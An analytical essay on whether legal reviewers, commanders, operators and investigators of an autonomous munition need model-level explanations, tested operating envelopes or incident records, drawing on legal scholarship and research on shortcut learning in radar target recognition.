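Even an army that published every record could not explain in plain words why its munition gave the truck a score of 0.90. Some people think nobody needs that explanation, because a well-tested operating envelope is enough. They argue that the reviewer, the commander, the operator and the investigator all want to predict or limit the weapon's effects, and that tests in stated conditions let them do both. They also think explanations of the model are too unreliable to add anything.

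All of this can be challenged. The investigator wants to understand a past event, and test results cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test.

### Wood's doubts about explainable AI

Wood (2024) defends much of this position in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, arguing that explanations mostly help the engineers who design a weapon or look for its faults, and do little for the people who use it.

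If a weapon attacks while out of contact, nobody can read an explanation at the time. An explanation written beforehand isn't much more useful, because the developers can't know what the weapon will encounter, from which angle or in what light. They would have to write either a very long list of relevant factors or a short one that may omit the factor that matters.

A bad explanation can do harm if an operator is watching. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of one dog photograph, showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", look almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would think the program had relied on sensible parts of the photograph.

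Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and put less effort into training people on each particular system. Wood can tell apart six ways in which a pet dog, Buddy, sniffs the ground, and could describe them all in writing for a stranger. But a stranger who reads that one kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic won't know what to compare it with.

Wood's argument is convincing about heat maps for an operator with seven seconds. It doesn't extend to everyone, since Wood thinks engineers should have explanations wherever possible, and reviewers and investigators both rely on engineers to find faults. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, and an outside investigator can't assume that.

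Others defend the envelope for different reasons. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that unpredictability need not rule out a weapon, even one that keeps learning, if people use it only under restricted conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly treats unreliability as a reason to limit how, when and where people use a weapon.

### When opacity breaks the law

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) reaches the stricter conclusion that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law of armed conflict. It examines what the law requires before a state adopts a weapon, before an attack and after an attack.

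The commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough, and good test results could supply most of this.

After an attack in which the weapon made an error, its user must find the cause and correct it, or withdraw the weapon if they can't. The envelope isn't enough to meet this duty, because an error rate doesn't identify the cause of an error.

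Kwik and Van Engers also warn that opacity can protect people from blame, because they can claim they didn't foresee what the machine would do. They discuss Coscia, an American trader whose program manipulated a market by placing orders that were never meant to be filled. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that did this. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned the tactic by itself, proving intent would have been much harder.

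The munition's commander would find it harder to plead ignorance after reading the dusk error rates.

In a later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), the same two researchers consider how to choose between a more accurate model and a more explainable one. As the Asser Institute (2024) summarises the dilemma, simpler models usually make more errors, while opaque ones make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that the law sets a minimum for both qualities, and that performance takes priority once a model has reached both. If P is performance and X is explainability, the rule is

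choose the model with the highest P among those with P ≥ P_min and X ≥ X_min

Say an army can choose among the opaque and fully readable models compared earlier and one in between:

| Model | Guns detected | Trucks mistaken for guns | What engineers can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 95% | 1% | The cause of most errors, but only by replaying them |
| Partly readable | 93% | 1.5% | The cause of most errors, from the model itself |
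| Fully readable | 85% | 3% | Every output |

A 2% limit on false alarms rules out the fully readable model. The choice between the other two depends on X_min. The opaque model is the better choice if engineers only need some way to find the cause of most errors, but the partly readable one is better if they must be able to find it in the model itself. The general rule doesn't settle which requirement applies, and disagreements about explainability are mostly about this question.

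### What explanations might add

Salmanowitz (2018) wrote *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the legal site Lawfare as DARPA was about to assess the first phase of its explainable-AI programme. Salmanowitz accepts that an explanation doesn't make a weapon any better at telling civilians from combatants, but argues that it could show testers which cues the weapon uses and where its ability ends. Operators could notice early mistakes in the weapon's analysis, and responsibility would fall more clearly on whoever chose to delegate the task after seeing how the weapon worked.

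Salmanowitz also suggests designers could let a weapon attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. For example, the munition might dive only if most of the area highlighted on its saliency map lies on the vehicle. This would stop some attacks triggered by mud, but not those triggered by a pipe that the model mistakes for a barrel. Testers could measure the effect. If they found that the rule cut false alarms from 1% to 0.6% and detection only from 95% to 94%, those results would give the army good reason to rely on the explanation in this way, even if nobody was sure that the maps were accurate.

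Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes a more demanding argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law expects commanders to make honest, reasonable judgments and to verify targets. Sullivan thinks this is difficult unless they know what information led a system to recommend a target and how the system weighed it.

For a gun in a field, the information may be enough, because an analyst who has the picture can look for a barrel without knowing how the model weighed each part of the image. Sullivan's argument is much stronger for software that marks people as fighters. If the software bases a score on hundreds of phone and location records, the analyst has no visible feature to check. The analyst needs to know which records raised the score to find out, for example, whether somebody else was using the phone that week. Knowing that 10% of the people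 on the list are there by mistake doesn't help the analyst decide whether a particular person is one of them.

### Whether a killing demands reasons

Some philosophers think no error rate would be low enough to justify autonomous weapons. *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (Brand, 2023) calls for a complete ban. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Brand argues that the rules of war include a duty to respect people as ends in themselves, that this requires a relationship in which both sides can give each other reasons, and that a machine can't take part in one.

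If Brand is right, the envelope isn't enough, but a look inside the model wouldn't help either. A list of the features that raised a score to 0.90 gives the cause of an attack, but not a reason that anybody could offer to the gun crew. The Harpy would be just as unacceptable as the munition, even though an engineer could in principle explain its attacks from its library of radar signals. Brand's argument is therefore against autonomy, whether or not the weapon is opaque.

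People can still give reasons for launching the munition, for example that the guns were shelling a town. But they had no reason to kill the truck driver, so they owe the family an account of what went wrong.

### Two models with the same score

Imagine two versions of the munition's model. One recognises guns mainly by their barrels and the other mainly by the churned mud around them. In the tests most of the guns stood in mud and most of the trucks were on dry roads:

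| Test pictures reported as artillery | Barrel model | Mud model |
|---|---|---|
| Guns on mud | 171 of 180 | 177 of 180 |
| Guns on dry ground | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Trucks on mud | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Trucks on dry ground | 10 of 980 | 2 of 980 |
| All guns | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| All trucks | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |

A legal reviewer who sees only the totals will treat the models alike. After a week of rain, when all 20 trucks in the quiet area are driving through mud, the mud model can be expected to raise about eight false alarms instead of 0.2.

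Something similar happens with real systems. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) compared two networks, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other on radar images. Both were tested on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, including a self-propelled gun, and both identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Shaya then blacked out the vehicle in every image and trained the networks again. From the background alone, the photograph-trained network still identified 73.3% and the radar-trained one 79.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

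This measures how much each network can learn from the background, which may differ from how much the original networks relied on it. But Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which removing the background from images reduced an already trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%.

None of these results required looking inside a model. Other researchers had shown as early as 2004 that recognition methods were exploiting the backgrounds in MSTAR. Explanation methods later confirmed it, including the one used in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), which divides the credit for a score among the target, its shadow and the background. According to the paper, the problem normally doesn't show up in test scores because the training and test images have similar backgrounds.

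More testing in mud would therefore have protected the reviewer, but another 1,000 trucks on dry roads would have made the mud model look even better. Once somebody lists mud as a separate condition, it falls outside the envelope for both models, because even the barrel model's record of no errors in 20 trucks is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 14%. The reviewer can then exclude mud without knowing which model is which. A saliency map could help by prompting somebody to list mud separately.

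### A move to new terrain

If the army moves to another region, the commander is the person most at risk of relying on an outdated envelope. Shaya also tested this kind of change, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those places, but only 22.8% around factories, in towns and in woodland.

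Shaya then trained a network on the vehicles alone, with the surroundings blacked out. It got 94.7% right in the familiar places and 30.8% in the new ones. An engineer could have truthfully told a commander that this network did not use the background, yet the network would still have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time in the new places. Telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than telling guns from trucks, so the munition might do better. But knowing which parts of an image a model uses is not enough to predict how it will perform somewhere else.

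Tests in the new terrain would have been enough. For some changes, a commander may know there is a problem even without new tests. Radar accuracy depends on how steeply the radar looks down at a vehicle. Shaya found that networks got 57% right on average when the viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Since the army always knows the angle, Shaya proposes passing the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

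Testing takes time, though, and an army may not have results a day after it moves. If an engineer suspects that the model relies on dry ground, the commander should be more cautious, but a finding that it doesn't shouldn't make anyone less cautious. In the meantime, units could start with a few launches where there are no civilians and check what the munitions hit. The Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* (2025) describes a broadly similar proposal by Kwik for reducing civilian harm across successive deployments.

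### An enemy who paints decoys

An enemy might discover that a certain pattern of dark stripes makes the munition classify an object as a gun, and paint that pattern on sheds and abandoned trucks. Ordinary testing is much less useful here because the enemy doesn't choose patterns at random.

If one pattern in 10,000 fools the model, testers who try 500 random patterns have only about a 5% chance of finding one that works. An enemy who has captured an unexploded munition and can show its camera 50,000 patterns has a better than 99% chance. The model's error rate on the worst pattern the enemy can find is then what matters, and its average error rate over random patterns is almost irrelevant.

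Testers can respond by searching as the enemy would. Access to the model's weights helps them a great deal, because the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight in training can also determine how to adjust each pixel to raise the score. This access helps even if nobody ends up with a readable explanation of how the model works.

If the model's weaknesses are unknown, the reviewer can't tell how easily an enemy could exploit them, and the commander's estimates of correct and false alarms no longer hold. More testing helps, but it can't guarantee that the enemy won't find a pattern the testers missed. Kwik and Van Engers note that an enemy who is only trying to disguise a gun may unintentionally cause the weapon to mistake a civilian for a target, which makes it hard for the investigator to decide who is to blame.

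The commander's safest response is to rely on limits that don't depend on the model, such as a small number of munitions and an area where nobody lives.

### One unexplained error

Suppose the munition has ignored 5,000 civilian trucks and then attacks one. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, far below the 2% limit. The reviewer has no reason to withdraw approval, and Kwik and Van Engers agree that an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful. The commander and the operator can keep using it much as before.

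The investigator needs a look inside the model, because the 5,000 correct results don't explain the wrong one. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opacity undermines victims' right to a remedy, since it leaves unclear who was responsible and how the decision to kill was made.

Repeating the general tests is a poor way to find the cause. If the munition attacks only one rare type of tanker, which makes up one in 5,000 trucks, another 5,000 random trucks will include none about 37% of the time. But the investigator knows which vehicle the munition hit, so testers can film 20 tankers of that type. They can also replay the picture with changes, which may identify the feature responsible. In many cases, targeted testing would be enough to find the cause.

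Testing the model from outside doesn't always reveal the cause. Every small change to the picture might push the score below the threshold, so that no feature stands out, and the 20 tankers might cause no errors. The investigator needs engineers to examine the model itself only if both tests fail in this way. If the engineers find nothing either, the army can still restrict or withdraw the munition, but it won't know which conditions to exclude.

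### What current methods can deliver

Engineers can now do more than make saliency maps. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to imitate the inner calculations of an image model, using features that people can often recognise, such as "wheels" or "windows", and then traced how these features influence one another. To check that the features mattered, they disabled the ten most important ones for each of 50 classes of object. One model's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random features did not lower it.

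The method can also find shortcuts automatically, by searching for features that a model relies on but that seldom appear with the object. It showed that one model used graffiti to recognise freight wagons and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. In another test, a model had learned to associate water birds with water and recognised only 48% of those pictured on land. This is much like the mud model's trouble with guns on dry ground. Disabling the background features raised the model's accuracy on water birds on land to 71% and lowered its accuracy on land birds by only three points.

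Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features and that the diagrams don't fully capture cause and effect. They also worked with ordinary photographs, not data from weapon sensors.

Other results are mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that correction methods based on explanations generally worked better than the alternatives. But an automated tool for detecting shortcuts struggled when the features were complex or when the cases that would reveal the shortcut were very rare, as trucks with pipes would be. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detection a significant unsolved challenge and reports that one popular technique often fails on data unlike the training set. According to *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), many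 common methods estimate which parts of an image matter without establishing that those parts caused the answer.

A method's findings may still be hard to act on. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that many decisions rest on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant features. A reviewer might learn that a model uses both barrels and mud, but would still need tests to find out how much the mud matters.

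Explanations are less useful to the operator. In the user study *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow an AI's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones.

Explanations can give engineers good ideas about what to test and repair, but they can't yet replace the tests.

### The four roles and the three kinds of knowledge

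In the table below, "necessary" means people can't do the job properly without the knowledge, and "useful" means they can do it better or faster with it. The entries are for the munition, but an analyst checking software that marks people as fighters may well need a model-level explanation, unless there is enough independent evidence about each person.

| Role | Model-level explanation | Operating envelope | Incident record |
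|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Useful: it can suggest conditions to test, such as mud | Necessary: the reviewer has to foresee how often the munition will hit trucks in expected use | Useful: errors in the field can show that the approval needs another look |
| Commander | Unnecessary: error rates, traffic counts and fixed limits are enough to plan a mission | Necessary: the commander has to know where and when the error rates apply | Useful: past results show whether those rates still hold |
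| Operator | Unnecessary: seven seconds is too short to study one, and a second source is better evidence | Necessary: the operator has to learn in training when to distrust an alarm | Useful: recordings of real mistakes make good training material |
| Investigator | Useful: replay and targeted tests often find the cause, but engineers may have to look inside if they fail | Necessary: the investigator has to judge whether people could have foreseen the error | Necessary: without it, nobody can reliably reconstruct what the munition and the people did |
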